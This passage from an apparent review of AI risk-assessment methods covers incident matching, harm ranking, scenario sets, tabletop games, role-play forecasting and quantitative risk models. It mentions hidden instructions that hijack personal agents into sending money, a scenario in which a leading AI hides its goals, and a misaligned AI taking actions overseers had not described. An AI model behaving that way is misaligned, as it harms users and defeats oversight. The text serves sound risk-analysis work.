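Earlier tools had already used language models for parts of this work. AHA! generated examples of harm to different groups of people, and Farsight showed developers incident reports whose text resembled the instructions they were writing for an AI application. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, wanted matches based on more than similar wording. Their system has 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products, and originally described each by eight features, including its technology, field of use and users.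 It scores the relevance of an incident to a product as

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the incident and the product share that feature and 0 if they don't. The βs are weights learned from examples, similarity compares the two descriptions, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology received the largest weight.

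Some of the incidents that Tang and colleagues mention are directly relevant to the personal agent. Researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters, and an agent with access to someone's mailbox could send such emails from a trusted address. Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations and account information. The same fault would be worse in a product that also holds payment details. naviHealth used AI to deny insurance cover to patients who reportedly still needed care. An insurer's system might one day turn down a claim that an agent had filed, and the patient might not find out until it was too late to appeal.

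The researchers compared their ranking with one based only on text similarity. GPT-4o chose the new ranking in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, so the test partly measures GPT-4o's consistency. One researcher judged 50 of the comparisons by hand and made the same choice as GPT-4o in 86% of them, which is reassuring, although a check by a member of the team is hardly independent.

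Twenty-one students and researchers then tried the tool. Afterwards, they rated their plans for assessing a product more highly on all 11 measures, from clarity to rigour. There was no control group, and nobody else rated the plans, so an hour or two of thinking about risk without the tool might have had the same effect. The participants' comments were perhaps more valuable than their ratings. Their questions about vulnerable groups, national law and existing safeguards led to 13 new features. The share of comparisons won rose to 91.4%, but the judging criteria had also changed, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

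Incident records depend on someone noticing a harm and reporting it, so they probably omit a user who loses a little money to a badly chosen insurance policy. The records also lag behind the market. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products in the earlier part of the RiskLens collection and 18% of those added from November 2024 to June 2026. If a search finds few incidents involving personal agents, the most likely reason is that the products are new.

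### Putting the list in order

By now the team might have a hundred entries, many of them overlapping. It should merge those with the same cause and remedy, then put the rest in a rough order. Careful estimates of likelihood can wait until the list is short enough to justify the effort. For a first pass, it is reasonable to put severe harms that nobody can undo at the top, and to move a harm up if it falls on people who never agreed to the product. One possible ranking for the agent is:

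| Harm | Method likely to find it | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A hidden instruction makes the agent send money or private messages to a thief | Taxonomy, incidents | Severe, hard to reverse, and one attack can reach many users |
| 2. An abusive partner uses the agent to watch or control someone | Pre-mortem | Possibly life-threatening, and the victim may be unable to complain |
| 3. The agent pays a fake invoice because the approval screen leaves out the account details | STPA | Serious, but cheap to fix before release |
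| 4. Agent makers charge shops for favourable treatment | Futures wheel | Small loss per person, spread over a great many people |
| 5. Bulk bookings crowd out people without agents | Ethical matrix | Affects outsiders, though booking sites can limit it |
| 6. The agent pays twice after a page times out | Failure mode analysis | Common, but usually refundable |

Reasonable people could rank several of these differently. Someone who cares most about fairness might put the bulk bookings higher, and a bank would probably start with the invoices. The team should record the reasons for its ranking so that a later reviewer can tell a disagreement about facts from one about values. It should also keep the entries it ranked low, because a change such as a higher spending limit could move them up.

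### Do AI tools widen the list or only lengthen it?

Adding entries to a list of harms broadens it only if some of them are kinds of harm that the team would have missed. The wheel study contains evidence of both new kinds of harm and repetition. The simulated participants listed some political or economic harms, while people working without AI listed none. But at least four of the 21 risks that Fröhling and colleagues published for the companion chatbot end with heavier burdens on health services. Their step for removing duplicates took out only two of 27 risks in the run they examined closely.

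The simulated participants also missed some kinds of risk, and more runs did not fix this. The number of new risks levelled off after about 20 runs, and none concerned the environment. The seven specialists added 19 risks, including electronic waste from discarded toys. One specialist raised a concern more useful to a toy maker than another warning about declining social cohesion. They asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would hear about it.

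In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied teams rather than individuals. Fifty-four people took part in ten workshops, half with an AI assistant and half without. They considered either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donated kidneys, and experts then rated the results.

| | Risks listed, with AI | Risks listed, without AI | Novelty (1 to 3), with and without AI |
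|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 96 | 80 | 1.83 and 1.80 |
| Kidney allocation | 46 | 42 | 1.80 and 1.70 |

Neither difference in novelty was statistically significant. Raters found the chatbot risks from the AI-assisted teams more plausible and more severe. For the kidney system, the AI-assisted teams' risks were clearly better only in being more specific to that use. Each side had only three teams for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one talkative group could have changed the totals.

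The two studies seem to disagree about what AI adds. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks people listed were more systemic and longer-term than the AI's, which mostly concerned what the model could do. The wheel study found nearly the reverse. Different instructions probably explain much of this. The wheel study's simulated participants worked from a definition of systemic consequences, while the tool in Govers and colleagues' workshops was helping teams find risks that developers could fix. If so, a tool mostly adds the kinds of risk that somebody thought to ask for.

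None of these studies checked whether the harms on the lists later happened. Researchers could do this with fairly little effort by storing lists from teams working with and without AI, waiting two years and comparing them with new incident reports. The lists would need to have the same number of entries, since a longer list will match more incidents by chance.

### Whether people think less for themselves

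Workshop participants raised this worry themselves. One said the tool "is teaching them not to think". An early version, which offered unrequested ideas every five to seven minutes, struck people as intrusive and patronising. Govers and colleagues then rebuilt it to give hints on request, group similar ideas and find related incidents. With the new version, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, and people mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time. Its use under time pressure is more worrying, because one participant noticed that the team then became less critical of the suggestions, and safety teams with a launch date are usually short of time.

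Participants who had considered the chatbot with the AI tool were also less anxious, more confident in their ability to assess risks, and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or relative (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97 without AI). They may have been right to feel reassured, since they had also listed more remedies. But a search for harms that makes people like the product more calls for caution. A pre-mortem tends to have the opposite effect. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins, it reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising the plan did.

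Some people thought harder with AI help. One RiskLens user began with "a gut feeling" and could give reasons for the rating after reading the incident reports. Reading about real cases may well encourage more thought than accepting finished suggestions, though no experiment has compared the two. None of these studies asked participants to list harms for a new product a month later without the tool, which would be the most direct test of whether they had learned anything or lost a skill.

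In the meantime, teams can write down their own ideas before they open the tool, as several workshop groups chose to do. If they keep the two lists separate until the end, they can also see what the tool added.

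## Scenarios, role-play and simulation games

An entry on a list of harms usually covers the first event and the final damage, such as a hidden instruction in an email and an emptied bank account. A scenario also describes what happens in between, including how other people react. Planners use scenarios to test plans or estimate risks. They may write several deliberately different scenarios or one very detailed one, and they can also have people act out the parts.

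### Building a set of scenarios

Scenario builders first choose which decision the scenarios will inform, because that determines how far ahead to look and what to leave out. The British government's scenarios are meant to help officials test AI policies against conditions in 2030, so they include no new British government policies. If a scenario already included a licensing law, officials could not use it to find out what such a law would change.

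Next, the scenario builders list the forces that could shape the outcome and pick those that are both important and hard to predict. For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), officials consulted more than 70 experts and identified 27 uncertain factors. They grouped these under five headings: what AI could do, who would control it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. They included trends that seemed fairly certain, such as further gains in capability, as background in every scenario.

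The builders then combine the possible outcomes. Two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were incoherent or particularly implausible. This left 13, and experts voted to help choose the five most varied and interesting. After the vote, the office wrote full accounts of how each of these futures might come about.

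The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, followed a similar procedure for its own set. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, leaving out those that were mainly causes or effects of the others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how independently AI can work. Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations, so the team discarded every combination containing two or three answers that didn't fit together. It grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

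Deciding what fits together takes judgement as well as logic. The think tank ruled out a US-Chinese arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not see enough at stake. It also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers. This kept the set short, but someone reading only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that such models always lead to disaster. The think tank partly remedied this by publishing the combinations it discarded and its reasons.

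### The British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out in June, replaces the earlier set. It has six uncertainties, because reviewers had objected that the first version mixed up how widely people use AI with how many jobs it replaces. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

| | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
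|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be bad, since 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. A score of 1 can still involve change. Even in Slow Burn, AI systems are much more capable in 2030 than in mid-2026.

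In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 and organisations limit what AI may do on its own. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but downloadable models nearly catch up with the best private ones, which helps small businesses but lets attackers outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. Transformation Economy has equally capable AI, but two American companies dominate, British unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the leading system hides its own goals while the United States and China race each other.

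The most useful feature of this design is that two pairs of scenarios share a capability score. Officials can compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy to see how much depends on ownership, adoption and international agreements when the technology is the same. No scenario combines the fastest progress with good security, which is a notable gap. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios would leave a lot out.

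The changes from the first set show how quickly scenarios go out of date. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", with more attention to the benefits of open models. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became "Transformation Economy", and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5, since AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. The office merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced systems into "Take-Off", which made room for "Augmented Growth", a largely favourable future of the kind the first set had deliberately left out. Officials can use it to check also whether a cautious policy would give up large benefits.

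The Slow Burn scenario may still underestimate AI progress. The Government Office for Science notes that in February 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach roughly 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks, by the end of 2028. Yet in Slow Burn, where progress slows only after 2028, AI completes software tasks that would take a person days. METR's more recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, which makes the mismatch larger. The office says it did not simply extrapolate from one benchmark, which is reasonable. But a department that treats Slow Burn as the lowest plausible level of capability should probably raise that level.

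### Testing a policy against each scenario

The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they ask how a policy would perform in each scenario. In the third, they introduce a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone relied on, and see what fails as a result.

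Suppose a government wants to require personal agents to get the user's approval before every payment. In the Slow Burn and Augmented Growth scenarios, the rule works fairly well because people still check what their agents do. In Open Frontier, a fraudster can retrain a downloadable model to skip the approval step. In Transformation Economy, people override AI less and less, so many would approve payments without reading them. In Take-Off, people can barely understand what they are approving. A daily spending limit enforced by the bank would work better in Open Frontier and Transformation Economy, since it doesn't depend on the agent's design or the user's attention. Officials could have thought of a spending limit without scenarios, but the comparison gives them a reason to prefer it.

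The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios. It assumed that advanced AI would arrive, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and examined what each would mean for patients, staff and the care system. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible. Dropping the two slower scenarios focused the work, but it also removed the best test of whether the health service might spend too much on AI that arrives late. Open Frontier would also have been useful for examining cyberattacks on hospitals.

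The office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. This discourages officials from planning only for their favourite, but they need some estimate of probability and loss to decide how much to spend on a safeguard that matters only in Take-Off.

### One story in detail

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, took the opposite approach in *AI 2027* (2025), aiming for predictive accuracy and telling a single story of how AI might come to exceed human abilities by the end of 2027. The group started with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until it reached an ending. Then it threw the draft away and did it again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and later added a more hopeful ending that branches off from the first.

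A detailed story forces its writers to answer questions that a general proposal can leave open. The proposal to "win the race with China", for example, doesn't specify what the winner does the following month, but a detailed scenario has to. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends asking at every step what happens next and whether each party is acting in its own interests. While drafting a later scenario in which the United States and China would agree to pause AI development, the group realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its own policy priorities to match.

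Detail also makes a story easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%. They thought the early 2026 chapter, on AI that automates coding, had been very accurate, but the mid-2026 chapter looked more like a miss. In it, China starts to nationalise its AI research, which does not appear to have happened. They were grading their own work, but anyone can repeat the exercise because the predictions are public. Nobody could grade the British scenarios in this way, since the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

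The date in the title also misled people. When the project began, the lead author considered 2027 the most likely year, but by publication his median estimate had moved to 2028, and some colleagues expected a longer wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author suggested reading the scenario as an 80th percentile fast one, meaning events had only about a one in five chance of moving that quickly.

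### Why a vivid story seems more likely than it is

Adding a detail to a story can never make the whole story more probable, because everything in the shorter version must also happen in the longer one. With invented figures:

Chance that criminals use AI to shut down a large bank next year: 10%
Chance that they do it with a model stolen from an AI company: 10% × 20% = 2%

Many people would still find the second event easier to believe, since the theft explains how the criminals got such a powerful tool. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group's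 estimates were about three times as high on average, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways the break could come about.

The effect grows as a story gets longer. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing may think the ending is probable. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger, and adds that a story doesn't show which details its writers are sure of. It recommends notes on confidence, outside reviewers and policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

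This is a reason to distrust the exact sequence, but it does not make the general danger improbable. Thousands of different stories could end with a stolen model and a closed bank, and their probabilities add up. A planner should focus more on what many of these stories share, such as poor security at the AI company, than on the month of the theft.

### How a tabletop exercise works

Someone who writes a scenario alone has to imagine how everyone else will behave. In a role-play, different people each take the part of one party and make its decisions. A tabletop exercise is a role-play with a set starting point, a timetable and a facilitator who decides what follows from the players' choices, sometimes by rolling dice.

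A game about hidden instructions that hijack personal agents might have five roles: an agent maker, its main competitor, a bank, a fraud gang and a regulator. Each player gets a private briefing. The agent maker knows that its product has a flaw, the gang has found a way to exploit it, and the regulator has received only a few complaints. Each turn represents a week. Players may negotiate, then secretly write down what they will do, and the facilitator announces only what the others could see. In the debrief, everyone reveals what they knew and why they acted as they did. The group then separates the problems that real organisations would face from those that the game's rules created.

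In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic, combine different kinds of knowledge and use data. Avin sees weaknesses in the other methods. Novelists and film-makers need to entertain, tend to put AI inside robots, and rarely have to answer for misleading people. Academic experts argue more carefully, but each discipline covers only part of the subject, and their predictions tend to fare poorly because trends change direction and affect one another. Surveys collect what experts believe without showing why. Avin's thinking about these methods led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI.

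Avin makes a good case for having an engineer, a diplomat and an economist work through the same events together, but they may still get those events wrong. If all three have the same mistaken idea of how a government makes decisions, the game will contain the same mistake.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes another AI game, which lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts at the point in *AI 2027* where an American company has built an AI that codes better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The project has run it more than 30 times, with players who included AI company researchers and congressional staff. Most games ended with superintelligence, all included cyberattacks, and a few escalated to a third world war. These results don't show how likely each outcome is, because the organisers chose a tense starting point and players who have set aside four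 hours may prefer action to waiting. The games also helped to shape *AI 2027*, so they provide little independent support for it.

### How well role-play predicts decisions

The best-known evidence comes from a 2002 study by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher. He disguised six real conflicts and asked people to choose, from a short list, the decision the parties had eventually reached. Some people read the description and used their own judgment. Others were specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. A third group role-played the parties in the dispute, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

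| Method | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

In 2011 Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether people could get the same benefit by thinking hard about each party's point of view. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time across the nine conflicts they used. Students who thought through the roles were right 33% of the time, and a more experienced group of naval postgraduates was right 31% of the time. When groups of students acted out the roles, they were right 60% of the time. The interaction seems to matter, perhaps because a person who has just received an insulting offer reacts differently from someone who is only imagining it.

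These differences are large, but the studies have limits. Green collected hundreds of forecasts, but they covered only a handful of conflicts selected by the researchers, and a method that suits those cases may fail on others. The players also chose from a list that included the right answer, and nobody can supply such a list for AI in 2030. Each conflict had known parties with fairly clear aims, whereas an AI game may need someone to play a system more capable than any human, and that player can only guess how it would behave. Even under favourable conditions, role-play was wrong more than a third of the time. Green's results are a good reason to use role-play to predict how a competitor or regulator will react next, but a much weaker reason to trust a game that covers ten years.

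### What a game can reveal, and who acts on it

Games and detailed scenarios are most useful for finding problems that arise between organisations. In the game about personal agents, the bank might block all agent payments after the first thefts, which would leave disabled customers who depend on their agents unable to shop. A checklist for the agent maker could easily miss this, because the harm comes from another company's sensible reaction. The order of events also matters. If the competitor advertises its product as safer before the flaw is public, the agent maker may rush out an untested fix. The regulator might also find it has no power to order every company to switch off its agents over a weekend.

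There is much less evidence that such discoveries change decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first scenarios and regularly ask for them. It doesn't name a policy that changed as a result, and its account of the health department's work ends once the scenarios had been improved. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance, and the AI Futures Project says that its lead author testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. But this attention doesn't show that anyone chose a different policy. The clearest change was to the project's own plans, when it noticed the missing technology for checking a pause. Its next scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2040* (2026), is openly a recommendation, in which government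 action delays superintelligence until 2040.

Organisers could collect better evidence fairly easily. Before an exercise, they could ask participating officials to write down what they intend to do, then check six months later what those officials did. To separate the effect of the game from the effect of learning about the subject, they could give a similar group the same briefing papers but no game.

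Even a clear finding from an exercise can go unused. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived just over three years later, the government had not acted on many of the lessons.

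## Putting probabilities and losses on imagined harms

A scenario shows how a harm could come about. To decide how much to spend on preventing it, a company or government also needs some idea of how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. For familiar harms, past records supply much of this information. A drug company knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat, so the main unknown is how often a new drug will cause it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast this with advanced AI, where nobody has a full list of what could go wrong.

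### A probability needs a described event

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but have no basis for giving them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues think AI is harder, because the list of possible events is incomplete. People tend to fill the gaps from memory and assume that nothing worse than the worst disaster on record can happen. The essayist Nassim Taleb named this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

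Even when someone has described an event, its probability depends heavily on the wording. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) compares the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that some interaction does so during the year. Suppose a personal agent sends money to a thief once in every 100 million payments. Hardly any user would worry about a single payment. But if users together make 100 million payments a year, the chance of at least one theft in that year is

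1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 63%

The company could call the risk negligible and a regulator could say that a theft is more likely than not, and both would be right. An estimate therefore needs a defined event, time period and number of people.

### Scenarios for underwriters

American insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, the government sends them a description of an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost them. One recent description was of a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. It gave the place, the time and the area affected, so that insurers could check which of their customers were inside that area. The government asked mainly about losses and did not ask how likely the attack was.

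Carpenter and colleagues want to do this regularly for AI catastrophes, and to ask for frequencies as well. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves an event from the last group to the second. The procedure, which they call dark speculation, runs as follows:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
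2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency adds the imagined and observed risks together.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle starts again.

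The main reason for using two groups is that someone who has spent weeks working out a disaster may find it too convincing. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily say that it would almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues also want each story to include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, so that readers can consider a remedy as well as a loss.

### The arithmetic

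For events that people have observed, the basic formulas are simple:

frequency = number of events / number of years
expected yearly loss = frequency × mean loss per event

An event that happens once in 50 years has a frequency of 0.02 a year. If it costs $50 billion each time, the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

Carpenter and colleagues then consider an analyst who does no organised speculation and notices only a share π of the imagined risks. The analyst's estimate is too low by

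(1 − π) × frequency × mean loss

If π is 0.3, the shortfall is 0.7 × 0.02 × $50 billion, or $0.7 billion a year. If there are several kinds of catastrophe, the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls for each.

The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. The variance of the yearly loss is the frequency of events multiplied by the sum of the squared mean loss per event and the variance of that loss. If every event costs exactly $50 billion, the standard deviation is about $7.1 billion, or about seven times the expected loss of $1 billion. The analyst, who notices 30% of the risk, would estimate a standard deviation of about $3.9 billion. This variation matters to anyone who has to pay, because they will owe nothing in most years but $50 billion whenever an event occurs.

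The first formula gives a frequency of zero for any event that has never happened, so the underwriters have to estimate the frequency of an imagined event from their own judgement. A short period without a catastrophe does little to narrow their estimate. If a catastrophe happened once a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years, and capable AI agents have not been in wide use for much longer than that.

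### How much of the advantage is built in

Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, because nobody knows the true figures. They also assume, in a footnote, that the analyst can't estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters can. Given these two choices, anyone who leaves out part of the risk is bound to do worse.

The result can change if the underwriters are wrong. Suppose the event in the example happens once in 500 years, so the true expected loss is $0.1 billion a year. The underwriters' figure of $1 billion is then too high by $0.9 billion, and the analyst's $0.3 billion is too high by $0.2 billion. The analyst is closer whenever the true figure is below $0.65 billion, halfway between the two estimates. This happens if the underwriters overestimate the loss by more than about 54%, which is a small error for an event that nobody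 has ever seen.

The analyst would be right by luck, though, and would have no description of the danger to give anyone who could prevent it. Carpenter and colleagues say their model leaves out much of the practical benefit of having such a description. That benefit seems a better reason than the formula to try the method.

In one version of the model, the underwriters' loss estimates contain random errors that average out to zero, so the expected loss stays correct and only its spread grows. Real errors may not cancel out, since underwriters who read the same story and use the same damage model can all leave out the same cost.

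Estimates inflated by fear are a more serious problem. Because the method multiplies frequency by loss, one extreme story can dominate the total. A $10 trillion catastrophe with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year adds as much to the expected loss as the $50 billion event that happens once in 50 years. If a frightened panel put the catastrophe's frequency at 1 in 1,000 instead, the total would rise by $9 billion a year. An analyst who ignored the story would avoid this mistake, which might lead a regulator to ban a product for no good reason.

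Carpenter and colleagues hope that independent underwriters will lower their frequency estimates as the stories become more extreme. But their model assumes this, and they report no trial with real underwriters. Underwriters who misprice a policy can cost their employer money, but they lose nothing by answering a questionnaire badly, so an agency would probably have to pay them partly according to how well they answer related questions with known answers.

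A team that has described 50 catastrophes and estimated their probabilities and losses can also become overconfident. It may feel that it has covered the subject, although its total includes nothing for events that nobody has imagined. In another footnote, Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that speculators may underestimate the harm from such events, while people who have never tried to list the dangers may assume that it is very large. The agency could reduce the risk of overconfidence by stating next to every published total that it covers only the harms described.

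Insurers can't estimate the loss from a bomb without knowing where it goes off, but the chance of a bomb at a particular street corner on a particular morning is practically zero. Underwriters should therefore use a detailed scenario to estimate the loss, but estimate the frequency for the whole class of similar attacks.

The model covers only sudden catastrophes, so it would miss a gradual harm such as veterans losing access to human counsellors. It also treats each catastrophe as independent, but one newly discovered software flaw can lead to a series of attacks. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that a misaligned AI system might choose actions that its overseers had not described, and they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

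### Breaking a risk into steps

Underwriters who have to give one frequency for a complicated attack must weigh many things at once. Risk modelling instead splits the path to harm into steps and estimates each separately. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), this approach was first used on a large scale in a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. Its engineers worked backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and forwards from a first failure to its possible results. They knew the reactor's parts, whereas someone who models AI misuse also has to estimate what criminals, victims and defenders will do.

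The non-profit SaferAI and its partners published an unusually detailed attempt in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack with the same four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine is a ransomware attack, in which a group of about ten criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data, locks its files and demands money. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI:

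| | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

They reached the figure of ten groups by narrowing down a larger number. They assumed that about 700 criminal groups and individuals worked with the main ransomware suppliers, and that around 200 of these were teams of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the teams attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those that did both got in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine, which they rounded to ten.

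For the chance of success, they multiplied the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker had completed the one before. The main steps are getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining an administrator's powers (70%), spreading through the network (65%) and locking the files (80%):

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 11%

The most likely values therefore give 10 × 200 × 0.11, or about 220 successful attacks a year. At the same success rate, the two low values give about 8 and the two high values about 2,200. Both extremes are unlikely, since both factors would have to be unusually low or unusually high at once. To get a fairer range, Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together.

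The next task is to estimate what AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses this as a subtraction:

added harm = (attempts × success rate × loss) with AI − (attempts × success rate × loss) without AI

In an example with invented figures, AI increases total attempts from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. It also raises the chance of getting in from 60% to 75% and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 65%, which lifts the overall success rate from 11% to 18%. Together, these modest changes would more than double the number of successful attacks, from 220 to 540 a year. If each successful attack cost the victim $500,000, the added harm would be $160 million a year.

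Murray and colleagues had no direct measurements of such changes, so they asked experts to infer them from AI test results. For example, experts estimated how often an attacker would get in using a model that could solve every problem up to a certain difficulty in a set of hacking tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different specialists.

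In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated losses were higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The two decreases are partly a product of the method. The simulated specialists thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues used a standard formula for the mean of many of their quantities:

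mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of groups lies between 1 and 40 and is most likely 10, the mean is 13.5. If someone narrows the limits to 5 and 15 but keeps the same best guess, the mean falls to 10. The estimated risk drops by about a quarter, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer attackers.

### What the steps can hide

A long calculation can seem more reliable than its inputs. The figure of 200 attempts per group came from three rough estimates: 150 from how much work ten people could do, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a group would need to get paid. The last two depend on an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 20%, both would fall by half, so the estimates for the number of attempts and the success rate are not independent.

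Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, say that most current models treat their factors as independent, rarely with good reason. Two steps that each succeed half the time will both succeed a quarter of the time if they are independent, but half the time if the same skilled attackers always pass both. Checking for such links becomes laborious as a model grows, because 5 factors form 10 pairs and 10 factors form 45. Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by making the probability of each step conditional on the one before. The experts at the workshop did not agree on which kind of model suits which AI risk.

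*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses the advantages and drawbacks of smaller steps. An expert can estimate a small step more easily, and a defender can see where a safeguard would do most good. But the model may leave out a route that an expert would have considered in a single overall estimate, and different experts may have different routes in mind. To test their review process, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, though it shows only that one reviewer could catch deliberate errors in a field he knew well.

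The cybersecurity team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. It also says that a completely new kind of attack would need a different method, because there would be no earlier attacks to start from. Risk modelling therefore can't replace the search for events nobody has described yet. At present it is most useful for showing experts which step they disagree about, so that they know what to measure next.

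### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasters can measure how accurate their probabilities are when the events have a deadline. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Scores mean little without a comparison, because anyone can do well on easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

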